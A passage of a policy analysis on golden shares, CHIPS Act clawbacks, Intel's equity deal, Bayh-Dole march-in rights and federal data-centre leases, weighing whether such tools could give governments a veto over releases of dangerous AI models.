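U.S. Steel is a Delaware company, and Delaware law provides two ways to create a special share. If the charter already authorises it, the board can create a new series of preferred stock under section 151 of the *General Corporation Law*, as U.S. Steel had done before in its *Certificate of Designations of Series A Junior Preferred Stock*. Otherwise, the board and the shareholders can amend the charter under section 242, as they had done in an earlier *Certificate of Amendment*. The second option was easy once Nippon had agreed to the government's terms, because Nippon was buying the whole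 company and no other shareholders would remain to object.

A listed AI developer would find it harder to grant a golden share. Its board would have to persuade shareholders to accept a veto that might lower the value of their shares, unless the board already had authority to issue preferred stock with veto rights.

Placing the consent rights in the charter also avoids Laster's objection to the Moelis agreement. Delaware law clearly lets a class of shares carry special rights, but the June 2025 clause instead gives the consent rights to Trump and the two departments by name, without mentioning the holder of the Class G share. For this reason, The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* argues that the arrangement is not a traditional golden share.

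The company has since restated its June charter, which was the fifth version. Trump's November letter cites the sixth and places his designee's powers in the same article as the right to appoint the Class G director. A government that wants a similar veto over an AI developer should attach the consent rights expressly to the share, since courts know how to deal with class rights.

#### What a court could review

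The leading case on CFIUS is *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2014. President Obama had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects in Oregon. Section 721 bars courts from reviewing a president's finding that a deal threatens security, and the judges accepted this. But they held that Ralls had a constitutional right to know about the decision, see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

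The Ralls judgment gives companies a fair procedure, but a president can listen to a company's rebuttal and still make the same finding. *Tools of Statecraft* notes that the statute does not exempt the terms of a national security agreement from review in the same way. A company could therefore challenge a term, but it would have to show that the term did not address a concern the government itself had defined.

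A company could also argue that a term violates its constitutional rights, although *Ralls* did not settle whether courts can hear every such claim against CFIUS. The government generally may not require someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. *Tools of Statecraft* finds no term in the U.S. Steel charter that raises this problem. An AI developer would have a stronger case, because it could argue that publishing a model's weights is speech and that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring approval in advance.

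#### Who would sue?

U.S. Steel and Nippon are the obvious parties to challenge a refusal of consent, but they have strong reasons not to. Nippon accepted the terms to buy the company, and the June 2025 order makes its ownership depend on continued compliance. A lawsuit over one plant could put a purchase worth nearly $15 billion at risk.

The Deep Dive suggested that shareholders might sue U.S. Steel's directors for agreeing to the share. But the former shareholders received $55 a share in cash, and Nippon, the new owner, agreed to the arrangement. *Tools of Statecraft* adds that officers or employees might be able to sue if a term violated their own constitutional rights, though a rule against closing plants seems unlikely to do that.

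The Granite City workers had the most to lose in September 2025, but the charter clause gives them no rights. If Lutnick had decided to let the plant stop, they could not have used the clause to make him refuse consent. People at risk from a dangerous AI release would be in the same position if a minister chose not to veto it.

### Fast, but without a standard

The government used the share to get U.S. Steel to reverse its decision about two weeks after the company notified workers, and the plant never stopped. The government did not have to pass a law, win a lawsuit or pay the company. The charter named Granite City and gave a date, so Burritt could not easily argue that the government had no say over the plant.

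*Tools of Statecraft* also argues that the share is more flexible than an ordinary national security agreement, which typically sets fixed rules, because the company can try to persuade the government to consent. This flexibility is an advantage when circumstances change. The commentary further argues that the share obliges the company to act loyally in the government's interest as a shareholder. That goes too far, because the consent rights only let the government stop listed actions, and in September 2025 U.S. Steel showed no particular loyalty to that interest before Lutnick called.

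The share also departs less from past practice than its critics suggested. David Plotinsky, who used to run the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that it worked much like an ordinary CFIUS agreement. Such agreements have long required companies to keep operations in the United States and put government-approved directors on their boards. But Plotinsky had not seen one that required capital spending or gave the government stock.

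The flexibility that *Tools of Statecraft* praises is also the share's main weakness. The charter specifies, often in detail, which decisions need Trump's consent, but sets no criteria for when he should give it. Trump could refuse to let U.S. Steel close a plant because the army needs the steel, because an election is near or because he dislikes the chief executive, and the clause would allow all three refusals. The European Court of Justice rejected France's share in Elf because it lacked such criteria.

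These motives are hard to tell apart at Granite City. In his November letter, Trump says that national security depends on U.S. Steel's production facilities. But the plant had made no steel of its own since 2023, and the trade analyst Scott Lincicome, quoted in Techdirt, argues that the armed forces need very little domestic steel and get none from U.S. Steel. Protecting 800 jobs was popular with both parties. The intervention looks more like industrial policy than defence, although a government worried about a long war might also want to keep spare mills open.

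The union, whose members benefited at Granite City, had complained in June 2025 that Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* (2025). Velazquez warned in the same article that the company's strategy could now change from one administration to the next, as regulation does. Such changes would be a serious problem for an AI veto meant to prevent rare disasters, since a developer could wait for a president more willing to consent.

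Cooley and colleagues also worry that foreign companies, including those from allied countries, will invest less if they expect to have to give the government a permanent say over the business. They add that a later president could reopen the deal, because Trump's June 2025 order kept the standard provision he had used to reopen Biden's decision.

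## The CHIPS Act guardrails and Intel

Two months after obtaining its golden share in U.S. Steel, the Trump administration made a very different deal with the chipmaker Intel. Intel's subsidy agreement had limited who could buy the company or its factories, and had let the Commerce Department demand its money back if Intel broke the terms. In August 2025 the department gave up most of these rights and instead took about a tenth of Intel's shares, which it promised to vote largely as Intel's directors recommend.

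Some conditions survived because Congress wrote them into law. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to make semiconductors in the United States. Its "guardrails" bar those companies from helping to build up the chip industries of "foreign countries of concern", which are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and any others the commerce secretary adds. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that administers the subsidies, set out the detailed rules in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), which became part 231 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Officials call the two main prohibitions "clawbacks", after the penalty for breaking them.

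### Chip factories abroad

Under the expansion clawback, for ten years from the date of the award, the company may not make a significant transaction that materially expands its chipmaking capacity in a country of concern. At an existing plant, an increase is material if it exceeds 5% of the capacity recorded in the company's agreement with Commerce. For most chip plants, capacity means the number of wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) that the plant can start processing in a year.

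Only growth that comes from a new cleanroom, production line or other physical space counts towards the 5%. On this wording, a company could raise output by much more than 5% by installing faster machines on its existing lines.

The limits are looser for older, or "legacy", chips, which include processors of the 28-nanometre generation or older. A company may expand an existing legacy plant by more than 5%. But if new space adds 10% or more to the plant's capacity over the life of the agreement, the plant no longer counts as an existing one. The company may then expand it, or build a new legacy plant, only if at least 85% of the output by value goes into finished products used in a country of concern. Some older designs, such as radiation-hardened chips, get no exemption because Commerce considers them critical to national security.

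The first version of the rule defined a material expansion as an increase at "an existing facility", which suggested that a company could take the subsidy and build a new plant in China. NIST corrected the definition in December 2023, three months after publishing it. NIST did not have to consult the public again, because federal law exempts rules about grants and contracts from that requirement.

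That exemption would be useful for a condition on AI, since officials could update the list of dangerous capabilities much faster than they could amend most regulations. They might still have trouble applying the new list to a company that had already signed, because the chip rule provides for changes to an existing agreement by mutual consent.

### Research partners and licences

The technology clawback applies for the term of the award. It bars the company from knowingly doing joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or licensing technology to one, if the technology raises national security concerns.

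Foreign entities of concern include organisations on several American sanctions and export control lists. They also include any company with its main place of business in China or another listed country, and any company in which the government of such a country holds at least 25% of the votes, shares or board seats. Some companies asked for a definition limited to lists they could check. NIST refused, saying that Congress had set the criteria and that companies could investigate their own partners. A company also acts "knowingly" if it deliberately avoids finding out who it is dealing with.

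The rule still allows ordinary business, including work on technical standards, customer support and research within a company's own corporate group. Companies may license patents, but not trade secrets or know-how. They may also continue projects that were under way when Commerce identified the technology as sensitive, provided the agreement records them.

Companies could try to evade the prohibition through a parent or sister company that had received no subsidy. Commerce can therefore add terms that let it recover up to the full award if a related company does what the recipient is barred from doing. Policing the other party to a deal is harder. One commenter warned that China could easily create small research bodies that only looked independent, and that the US government would need more staff to track them.

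### From notification to repayment

Suppose Tarn, a fictional chipmaker, has received $2 billion for a factory in Texas. It also owns a plant in China that makes advanced chips, with a recorded capacity of 100,000 wafers a year. Tarn wants to add a production line there that would make another 8,000 wafers a year. This 8% increase would exceed the limit.

Tarn must notify Commerce of the plan, and would have to even if it thought an exception applied. Its chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must certify that the notice is accurate and complete, and a false statement can be a federal crime. Commerce then checks whether the notice is complete. A commenter proposed a ten-day limit for this check, but NIST declined because the documents might be long.

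Once Commerce accepts the notice, it consults the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence, and has 90 days to make an initial determination. Days spent waiting for more information from Tarn don't count. If Commerce says no, Tarn has 14 days to ask for reconsideration, and Commerce has another 60 days to reply. Without pauses, the review could take 164 days.

If the final decision is still no, Tarn must abandon the production line, and its chief executive must certify within 45 days that it has done so. A company that drops the plan before starting work keeps its award. If Tarn builds the line anyway, it owes the government the full $2 billion, plus interest from the date of the final decision. Commerce can refer the debt to the Justice Department.

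Commerce can also negotiate a "mitigation agreement" that reduces the security risk, and then waive some or all of the repayment. For example, Commerce might let Tarn keep the new line to make only older chips.

If Tarn had kept quiet, Commerce could have opened a review on its own initiative. The department may use information from anyone, including an employee or a competitor, and the rule provides an email address for tips.

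The technology clawback, by contrast, does not require companies to give advance notice, so Commerce will often learn about a forbidden partnership only after it has begun. Once Commerce opens a review, the company has three business days to answer questions unless it gets an extension. If Commerce confirms that the company itself broke the prohibition, it must recover the entire award. Commenters asked for a mitigation option here too, but NIST replied that under the Act the secretary "shall recover the full amount".

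A mandatory penalty may frighten companies, but it could also make officials reluctant to find a breach. An official who learned that a company had done one small project with a Chinese laboratory would have to take back perhaps billions of dollars or decide that the project did not count.

There is no well-known case in which Commerce has recovered an award under either clawback. But much of what companies send to Commerce is confidential, so outsiders might never hear about a dispute that ended in a mitigation agreement. The awards are also fairly recent, and Intel signed its own in November 2024.

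### Intel's 2024 award

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to the American securities regulator, describes an award of up to $7.8 billion for factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon, plus $65 million for training workers. The Commerce Department would reimburse Intel's spending in stages, making each payment only after Intel reached a milestone such as completing a factory, producing wafers or winning an outside customer.

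The agreement went well beyond the guardrails. Intel promised to spend at least $35 billion on research and development in the United States between 2024 and 2028, and accepted limits on dividends and share buybacks. It also accepted limits on who could own Intel Foundry, the part of the company that manufactures chips. Intel might later turn the foundry into a separate company, and Commerce did not want to subsidise factories that then passed to an unsuitable owner. The limits applied if:

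- anyone acquired 35% or more of Intel, or otherwise gained control of it;
- Intel's stake in a separate, privately held foundry company fell below 50.1%;
- the foundry company became public and anyone acquired 35% or more of it while Intel was not its largest shareholder;
- Intel lost control of the foundry company in some other way.

A Commerce Department spokesman said the department was negotiating change-of-control terms with all companies receiving direct grants, according to The Edge Malaysia.

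Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) let it do most of these deals without Commerce's consent if they met certain conditions. Intel and the foundry would have to make commercially reasonable efforts to complete the subsidised projects, pursue a strategy of making leading-edge chips in the United States, and together spend at least $5 billion a year on chip research there. If the foundry changed hands, Intel would also have to keep buying at least 60% of its leading-edge manufacturing from it. The exemption did not apply if a foreign entity of concern gained control.

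One advantage of this design over the British ownership limits was that a potential buyer of Intel's foundry could read most of the conditions and plan around them, whereas Southern Company could not have known in advance what would make it an acceptable owner of National Power.

#### What Commerce could do about a breach

If Intel broke the ownership limits, Commerce could demand back some or all of the money, end the award and reject Intel's future applications. But Intel had the right to resolve the breach by repaying everything it had received under the award. Intel could not cause a breach in order to use this right, and Commerce could block its use by starting a formal dispute within thirty days. Intel's total liability was capped at the money it had received, except in cases of fraud and some claims by third parties. A buyer who wanted Intel enough could therefore have treated repaying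 the subsidy as part of the purchase price.

The agreement let Commerce ask a court to order Intel to keep certain other promises, and Intel agreed not to argue that money would be an adequate substitute. These promises included the guardrails and Intel's duties to report to Commerce and admit inspectors, but not the ownership limits. So Commerce could have asked a court to stop an expansion in China, but if Intel sold its foundry, the agreement offered mainly financial remedies.

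Having to repay the subsidy might discourage a developer from releasing a model, but a court order could forbid the release in advance. A government that wants this remedy should state in the contract that a court may enforce the release condition directly.

### Grants become shares

By August 2025 Commerce had paid Intel about $2.2 billion of the award. On 22 August the two sides agreed to turn the rest into a share purchase. Intel (2025) announced that the government would buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake.

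The government had already promised Intel the $8.9 billion. About $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of the 2024 award, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a separate program to make chips for national security uses. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August shows that the announced price was an average. Commerce would get 274.6 million shares at $20.74 each for the first sum and 158.7 million at $20 each for the second.

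The purchase closed on 27 August. Intel received the $5.7 billion immediately and issued the first group of shares to Commerce. It placed the others in escrow, where a third party holds them until the Secure Enclave payments arrive. If some of that money never arrives, for whatever reason, Commerce still gets half of the remaining shares without paying for them, and the other half lapse. Commerce could therefore receive tens of millions of shares even if Congress refused to fund the program.

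#### A shareholder that follows the board

Intel called the stake "passive ownership, with no board representation or other governance or information rights", according to CRN's *Intel’s US Equity Deal*. Commerce must vote for the directors that Intel's board nominates and follow the board's recommendations on other proposals.

The agreement's exceptions let Commerce vote as it likes if a proposal would break the share agreement, make it much harder for Intel to comply, or materially harm Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception could be quite broad, and Commerce might use it to vote against a buyer it distrusted. Even then, it would have only about a tenth of the votes and could use them only on matters that reached the shareholders.

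The agreement makes Intel's directors more secure because the government must normally vote for them. Intel warned investors that the agreement would reduce other shareholders' influence over the choice of directors. A similar stake in an AI developer could make the public less safe. If other shareholders tried to replace directors who were releasing models recklessly, the government would normally have to vote to keep them.

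#### The foundry warrant

Commerce also received a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. If Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51% before 27 August 2030, Commerce can buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each.

The warrant discourages Intel from selling the foundry, but the size of the penalty depends on Intel's share price. If the shares traded at $40, Commerce could make roughly $4.8 billion, and the other shareholders would bear the cost through dilution. If they traded at $18, Commerce would have no reason to use the warrant. The penalty is also the same whether the buyer would look after the factories or close them.

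Commerce cannot use the warrant to prevent a sale. The warrant would only let it buy more shares afterwards, and the same voting restrictions would apply to them.

### What Intel no longer has to do

When the share purchase closed, Commerce released Intel from most of the 2024 agreement. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 29 August summarises the changes, which the table compares with the original terms.

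| Subject | November 2024 | After August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover of Intel | A buyer of 35% or more had to meet set conditions or get Commerce's consent | Restrictions only on prohibited persons and foreign entities of concern |
| Sale of the foundry | Intel had to keep 50.1% of a private foundry company, meet set conditions or get consent | No general consent requirement, but falling below 51% triggers the warrant |
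| Payment | In stages, after milestones | Immediate, because Intel certified that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs |
| Share of profits | Commerce could take part of any unusually high cash flow from the projects | Removed |
| Research spending | At least $35 billion in the United States by 2028 | Removed |
| Dividends and buybacks | Restricted | Intel may not use CHIPS Act money for them |
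| Guardrails | Both clawbacks apply | Both clawbacks still apply |

Commerce had a reasonable financial case for this exchange. The original agreement capped its share of a project's profits at 75% of what it had paid for that project. As a shareholder, it can earn much more if Intel recovers. Intel also got its money without waiting for the milestones. But Commerce gave up a right to refuse certain buyers, and the warrant only lets it profit from a sale it might have wanted to stop.

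The remaining restriction on owners may also be weaker than it looks. Intel breaches it by becoming a foreign entity of concern or another prohibited person during the "period of performance". Intel's *Implementing Amendment to Direct Funding Agreement* (2025) ends that period once Intel has spent $7.865 billion, the maximum award, on eligible costs. To receive the money, Intel had to certify that it had already spent this much. Read literally, the restriction therefore expired almost as soon as the two sides rewrote it, although Intel's filing lists it among the terms that remain. CFIUS could still review a foreign takeover of Intel, so early expiry may not matter much here. It would matter more for a condition on AI releases if no other law imposed a similar restriction.

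The amendment made a similar change to the deadlines for Intel's factories. Under the 2024 agreement, Commerce could recover money if Intel didn't complete a project by a set date. Completing a project meant reaching nearly all its milestones. The amendment kept the dates but redefined completion as spending the money, so Intel can now meet the deadline for its Ohio project without finishing the factory there. If Commerce had changed the dates themselves, it would have had to follow the Act's rules on waivers and on notifying Congress.

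Commerce could not bargain away the two clawbacks, because the Act requires them. But five days after the share agreement, it removed most of the conditions that existed only in the contract. British ministers had likewise traded their power over Britoil for promises from BP. A legislature that wants a condition on AI releases to last should put it in a statute, since a ministry may later trade away a contractual one for shares or jobs.

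#### Doubts about the deal's legality

Intel told investors that Congress, the courts or a later administration might decide that all or part of the deal was "unauthorized, void or voidable". The CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and "other transactions", and lets the commerce secretary make agreements on terms the secretary considers appropriate. Commerce can argue that taking shares in return for a payment is one such term. Opponents can reply that Congress provided the money to get factories built, and that Commerce used it to acquire stock while relaxing the requirement to build them.

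Intel also warned of possible litigation. Existing shareholders had an obvious complaint, because Intel diluted their holdings by issuing the new shares below the market price. The agreement protects Intel only against Commerce, so other parts of the government can still challenge the agreement. Commerce can also change the terms on its own to comply with future federal law.

Intel also warned that having the US government as a large shareholder could subject it to foreign subsidy laws or other restrictions abroad, where it made 76% of its 2024 revenue. The same warning would apply to many AI developers. ByteDance faced a related problem when American politicians cited the Chinese state's 1% stake in its subsidiary as evidence against TikTok.

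Commerce could not transfer any of its Intel shares during the first year, but that restriction ended on 27 August 2026. It may now sell the shares it holds outside escrow, but only through offerings in which a group of banks sells to a broad range of investors, so it cannot pass a large block directly to a single buyer. If Commerce sold all its shares, it would lose its votes, but Intel would still have to obey the guardrails.

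### Rapidus

Japan has reportedly chosen to combine its subsidies with a golden share. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with backing from Toyota, Sony and other large Japanese firms, is trying to mass-produce advanced chips in Hokkaido and depends heavily on public money. Press reports in 2025 described a government plan to invest ¥100 billion and hold a golden share with a veto over some major decisions. If the share works as reported, Japan can refuse a sale of control, while the US government can only make a sale of Intel's foundry more expensive. Japan also had more bargaining power, because Rapidus was a new company with no established business to support it. Like the terms at Intel, the reported veto concerns ownership and management, and there is no indication that it covers what Rapidus makes for its customers.

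### What similar terms could reach at an AI developer

The American conditions covered where Intel built factories, whom it worked with and who owned it. They gave Commerce no say over whether Intel could launch a new chip. An AI developer could comply with equivalent terms and still release a dangerous model to the public.

Some of the terms would be useful anyway. If Larkfield, the fictional developer that received land and cheap power, had accepted a limit on new computing capacity in certain countries, officials could check compliance fairly well, because a large data centre is hard to hide and uses a lot of electricity. The limit would make it harder for Larkfield to move its work beyond the government's reach, but it would not affect a model that Larkfield released from its data centre at home.

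The ownership terms would be the easiest to copy. Larkfield could agree that nobody may acquire 35% of the company without either getting the government's consent or meeting published conditions. Just as a buyer of Intel had to keep paying for chip research, a buyer of Larkfield might have to maintain its budget for safety testing and keep giving the government its results. The conditions would protect some of Larkfield's safety work after a takeover, even if the government had no reason to distrust the buyer.

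#### When a rule about partners becomes a rule about releases

The technology clawback comes closer to controlling a release. The rule lets the commerce secretary add any technology that raises national security concerns, and does not expressly limit these additions to chips. An AI version could cover model weights and training methods, and stop Larkfield from sharing them with a Chinese laboratory.

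It is less certain that the chip rule's wording would cover publishing weights for everyone. The rule covers joint research, and contracts that make trade secrets or know-how available to another party. If Larkfield posted its weights online, it would not be choosing a Chinese partner, although a lawyer could argue that the download licence was a contract with every user. A better clause would expressly forbid Larkfield from making the weights available to a foreign entity of concern, including by publication.

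With that wording, a restriction on foreign partners would in practice ban open weights, because Larkfield could not reliably keep Chinese companies from obtaining a public file. This might suit a government worried about a particular model's military uses. It would be far too broad for a government that wanted to stop only dangerous models, since Larkfield could not publish harmless ones either. The clause would still let Larkfield offer a dangerous model as a service to domestic customers.

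It also might not cover internal deployment. The chip rule sensibly exempts research within the company and its corporate group, but copying that exemption would let Larkfield's staff use a dangerous model without telling anyone.

#### A condition on the release itself

A government could put a condition on AI releases into a subsidy contract. Such contracts can cover more than the project being subsidized. Intel's 2024 agreement covered the company's business strategy, research budget and choice of manufacturer as well as its factories. However, the law behind the subsidy might not permit a condition so far removed from what the subsidy pays for, and the developer might not accept it. Intel needed help to pay for very expensive factories, but a developer with plenty of private investors could turn the subsidy down.

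The chip rule's timetable would be too slow for AI. Its 164 days are nearly four times as long as the six weeks between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and the public announcement. But some of the rule's procedures would transfer well. The government could require Larkfield's chief executive to certify the results of dangerous-capability tests before a release, with criminal penalties for lying. It could also require Larkfield to answer its questions within three business days, and give employees an official address for reporting models that the company had not disclosed.

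The government would also need better access to information than Commerce had at Intel. Under the 2024 agreement, officials could inspect the subsidised factories and audit their records, but Intel did not have to reveal competitively sensitive information such as its manufacturing recipes. That was a sensible compromise for a chip factory, because inspectors can see whether a cleanroom exists without knowing how the company etches its wafers. At Larkfield, the sensitive information would include the model and its test results, which inspectors would need to see. The August 2025 amendment removed even the limited rights to inspect Intel, along with most of Intel's other promises.

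The final difficulty is that Larkfield could repay the subsidy and release the model anyway. Its contract would therefore have to let a court forbid the release even if Larkfield returned the money. By contrast, march-in rights, which let the US government license patents from research it has funded, do not depend on repayment.

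## Conditions on research patents and federal land

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses own the inventions they make with federal funding. In return, the Act gives the agency that funded the research march-in rights, which let it have an invention licensed to somebody else. A university that patents such an invention cannot escape these rights by returning the grant. No agency is known to have completed a march-in.

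### The grounds and the procedure

An agency can require the patent's owner, or a company with an exclusive licence, to license the invention to another applicant on reasonable terms. If they refuse, the agency can grant the licence itself, according to the statute's text on govinfo, the government's publishing site. PolicyRisk's *March-in rights* summarises the four grounds for doing this:

- The owner is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into practical use within a reasonable time.
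- The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting health or safety needs.
- They are not meeting requirements for public use set by federal regulations.
- The owner did not obtain a required agreement to manufacture in the United States, or a licensee broke one.

The procedure favours the owner. The agency first asks the owner informally for comments and allows 30 days for a reply. If it then opens a formal proceeding, the owner has another 30 days to object, and can bring lawyers and witnesses if the facts are disputed. The agency generally has 90 days after that to decide. If it misses the deadline, the proceeding ends and the agency cannot reopen it on the same facts.

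An owner who loses can appeal to the Court of Federal Claims within 60 days. If the agency acted because nobody was using the invention, its decision has no effect until the appeals are over. The statute does not impose this delay when the agency acts to meet a health or safety need. People who asked for a march-in and were refused have no similar appeal under the statute.

### Why the petitions failed

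Most petitions have gone to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research. It has refused every one.

CellPro, a small company in Washington state, sold a device that separated stem cells from bone marrow for cancer patients. A jury found that CellPro had infringed patents that Johns Hopkins University owned and the healthcare company Baxter had licensed. In 1997 CellPro asked NIH to make Hopkins license the patents to it. NIH refused because Hopkins and Baxter were working to bring their own product to market, and a court order let CellPro keep selling its device until regulators approved an alternative. NIH also did not want to intervene in the market to help one company.

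Later petitions mostly concerned prices. In 2003 Abbott raised the price of Norvir, an HIV drug developed partly with federal money, by about 400%. NIH refused a march-in the following year, reasoning that patients were already using the drug and that Congress should deal with drug prices. It rejected another Norvir petition in 2013.

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, invented the prostate cancer drug Xtandi with money from NIH and the army. Americans paid several times as much for it as patients in other rich countries. NIH refused march-in petitions in 2016 and 2023, saying the drug was widely available. In 2023 it also doubted that a march-in could finish long enough before the patents expired to do much good.

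The petitioners had a reasonable legal argument. The Act defines "practical application" partly by whether the public can get an invention's benefits "on reasonable terms", and a patient might well consider price one of those terms. But the law's two main sponsors, Birch Bayh and Bob Dole, wrote in 2002 that they had not meant the Act to let the government set prices.

The Biden administration proposed guidance in 2023 that would have let agencies consider whether a price was reasonable. The Trump administration had not withdrawn the draft when the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported on the dispute over Harvard's patents. A later government can therefore change how agencies interpret a statute without amending it.

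NIH's refusal over Fabrazyme, a drug for a rare inherited disease, is more troubling from a safety perspective. Its manufacturer, Genzyme, could not make enough after contamination at its factory, and patients had to take reduced doses. In 2010 they petitioned NIH to license another manufacturer. NIH refused because another company would have needed years to develop a version and get it approved, which was too late to meet the patients' need.

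### The threat to Harvard

In a letter on 8 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Harvard that the government planned to march in on its patents. He accused the university of breaching the "statutory, regulatory, and contractual requirements" attached to its federal research money, according to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025).

The letter combined two powers, as the law firm MBHB explains in *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*. The Commerce Department said it would begin licensing Harvard's patents to others, which is a march-in. It also said it would use a separate part of the Act to take ownership of inventions that Harvard had not disclosed in time. Higher Ed Dive, a news site on universities, reported that the patents at stake could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

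Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited* lists three alleged failures: late disclosure, too little preference for American industry, and too little effort to put inventions to use. Late disclosure can cost a university its patent but is not a ground for a march-in. The other two come closer to the statutory grounds, but Commerce would have to prove them for particular inventions. It had not yet done so, since the same letter announced "an immediate comprehensive review" of Harvard's compliance. Commerce also had a jurisdiction problem, because the Act gives march-in rights to the agency that funded the invention, and most of Harvard's federal research money came from other agencies, chiefly NIH.

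The administration was in a wider conflict with Harvard at the time and had frozen more than $2 billion of its research grants. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which supports the Act, responded that oversight must be "applied evenly to preserve trust in the system". A government can use even a right with four written grounds as leverage in an unrelated dispute, although the owner can resist by invoking the grounds and appealing.

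No compulsory licence or transfer of ownership resulting from the letter appears to have become public by early December 2026. JD Supra's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?*, published after the letter, states that no agency had exercised march-in rights in over 40 years.

### Is an unused right worthless?

Critics of NIH see march-in rights as a remedy the government refuses to use. NIH has repeatedly rejected petitions, so drug companies have little reason to fear the next one. The opposite interpretation is that agencies rarely need the right, partly because its existence leads owners to put their inventions to use. If a university quietly granted a licence to avoid a march-in, outsiders might never know.

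The critics are more convincing about prices. NIH repeatedly told companies that an available drug met the statutory test, so the threat was weak even apart from the long procedure. The deterrent may work better against an owner who leaves an invention unused. But owners usually want to earn money from their patents anyway, so the effect of the right is hard to isolate.

Supporters of restraint also worry that using the right would discourage companies from investing in publicly funded inventions. After NIH dropped a clause on reasonable prices from its research agreements with companies in 1995, the number of new agreements rose. NIH also introduced a simpler type of agreement around that time, so dropping the clause may explain only part of the increase.

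March-in rights are a weaker threat than the golden share in U.S. Steel, because the government has to start a case and win it to use them. An AI developer would probably take a release condition more seriously if it needed the government's consent before releasing a model.

March-in rights make an invention available to more people, so they would not themselves help stop a release. They also apply to inventions that can be patented, whereas a developer can keep its model weights as a trade secret.

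### What Executive Order 14141 asked for

President Biden offered companies federal land on conditions much closer to a safety review. Executive Order 14141, which he signed on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, required the defence and energy departments each to look for at least three sites where private companies could build data centres capable of training the most advanced AI models. The companies would pay market value for the land and pay for construction. They would get help with permits and grid connections, and the data centres were to be running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

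The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the departments to seek several terms in the leases, as far as the law allowed.

#### Security and investors

Companies would have to follow government standards for protecting their facilities, data and model weights against theft and other threats. The AI Safety Institute, a body within the Commerce Department that tested advanced models, would help choose the standards. The standards were not meant to keep every model private. When choosing between applicants, officials were also to consider each applicant's plans for commercialising or deploying model weights.

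Companies would have to report who was financing the data centre and the models running in it. They would also have to limit the involvement of any investor whom the defence or energy secretary considered a security risk. This could have helped against a hostile change of control, but it restricted involvement in the project and did not let the government veto a sale of the whole company.

#### Evaluation of models

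Anyone who owned or operated one of the data centres would have to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute. The memorandum would provide for "collaborative research and evaluations" to assess national security and other significant risks. It would cover models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site" and models involved in work done there.

This wording covered internal deployment, so if Larkfield, the fictional developer, had accepted the term in return for the land, the government could have asked to examine a model months before its release. Larkfield could have avoided the term only by keeping the model and the work on it off the site.

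But the order did not specify what would happen if an evaluation found a serious danger. Under the order, Larkfield did not have to wait for the results, fix the problem or get consent before releasing the model, so the government would get information but the company would still make the decision. The departments might have added such requirements when they negotiated the leases.

Another term would have required companies to offer the government access to their models for national security work at or below market rates. The government would then have been a potential customer for the models it was evaluating, which might have given it a reason to want a powerful one finished quickly.

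### One sentence to revoke it

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, about six months after Biden signed it, in one sentence of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order still offered federal land for data centres and added possible loans, grants and tax incentives, but it contained no requirement to let the government evaluate models.

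No lease appears to have carried Biden's terms. His order called for the departments to invite proposals by 31 March and announce winners by 30 June. The Department of Energy announced its first solicitation under Trump, for land at Idaho National Laboratory, in *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). It issued the solicitation on 8 September, nearly seven weeks after Biden's order was revoked.

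A signed lease would have been harder to undo, because revoking the order would not by itself have changed the lease's terms. The government and the company could still have agreed to remove those terms, as Commerce and Intel did with most of their subsidy agreement. Biden's order also required the defence secretary to issue security regulations within a year. Those regulations would have stayed in force until repealed, but Trump revoked the order before the deadline.

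### What later programmes require

The best public guide to the later conditions is the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which offered about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Applicants had to be American companies under majority domestic ownership and control. They could not transfer or sublet the lease without the department's written approval.

The department could also require advance notice of changes that might increase foreign influence, including investments from countries of concern and the licensing of technology in the project's field to those countries. The company would have to report any change in its board, along with each director's citizenship and voting rights. If the department found a serious risk that the company could not reduce, it could end the lease. The company could not appeal the finding.

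Losing the lease could be a severe penalty. The company would have to clear the site at its own expense, unless the department chose to keep the buildings without paying for them. A developer that repays a subsidy keeps its factory or data centre, but one that loses its lease could lose the building. It could still move its model elsewhere.

Neither the general lease requirements nor the list of possible mandatory clauses provides for government evaluation of models. One clause prohibits activities on the land that endanger the health and safety of workers or the community. A lawyer might try to apply it to a dangerous AI model, but a court would probably read it as a rule about physical hazards because it appears among rules about site security and land use.

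These conditions may never bind anyone at Oak Ridge. In August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department was not accepting the proposals it had solicited and had turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio.

The Department of Energy chose the investment company Brookfield to develop and operate a data centre campus at Paducah, Kentucky, where the government once enriched uranium. NextEra Energy will supply the power. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. The announcement describes commitments to build more generating and storage capacity than the campus needs and to help lower electricity costs, but no conditions on AI models.

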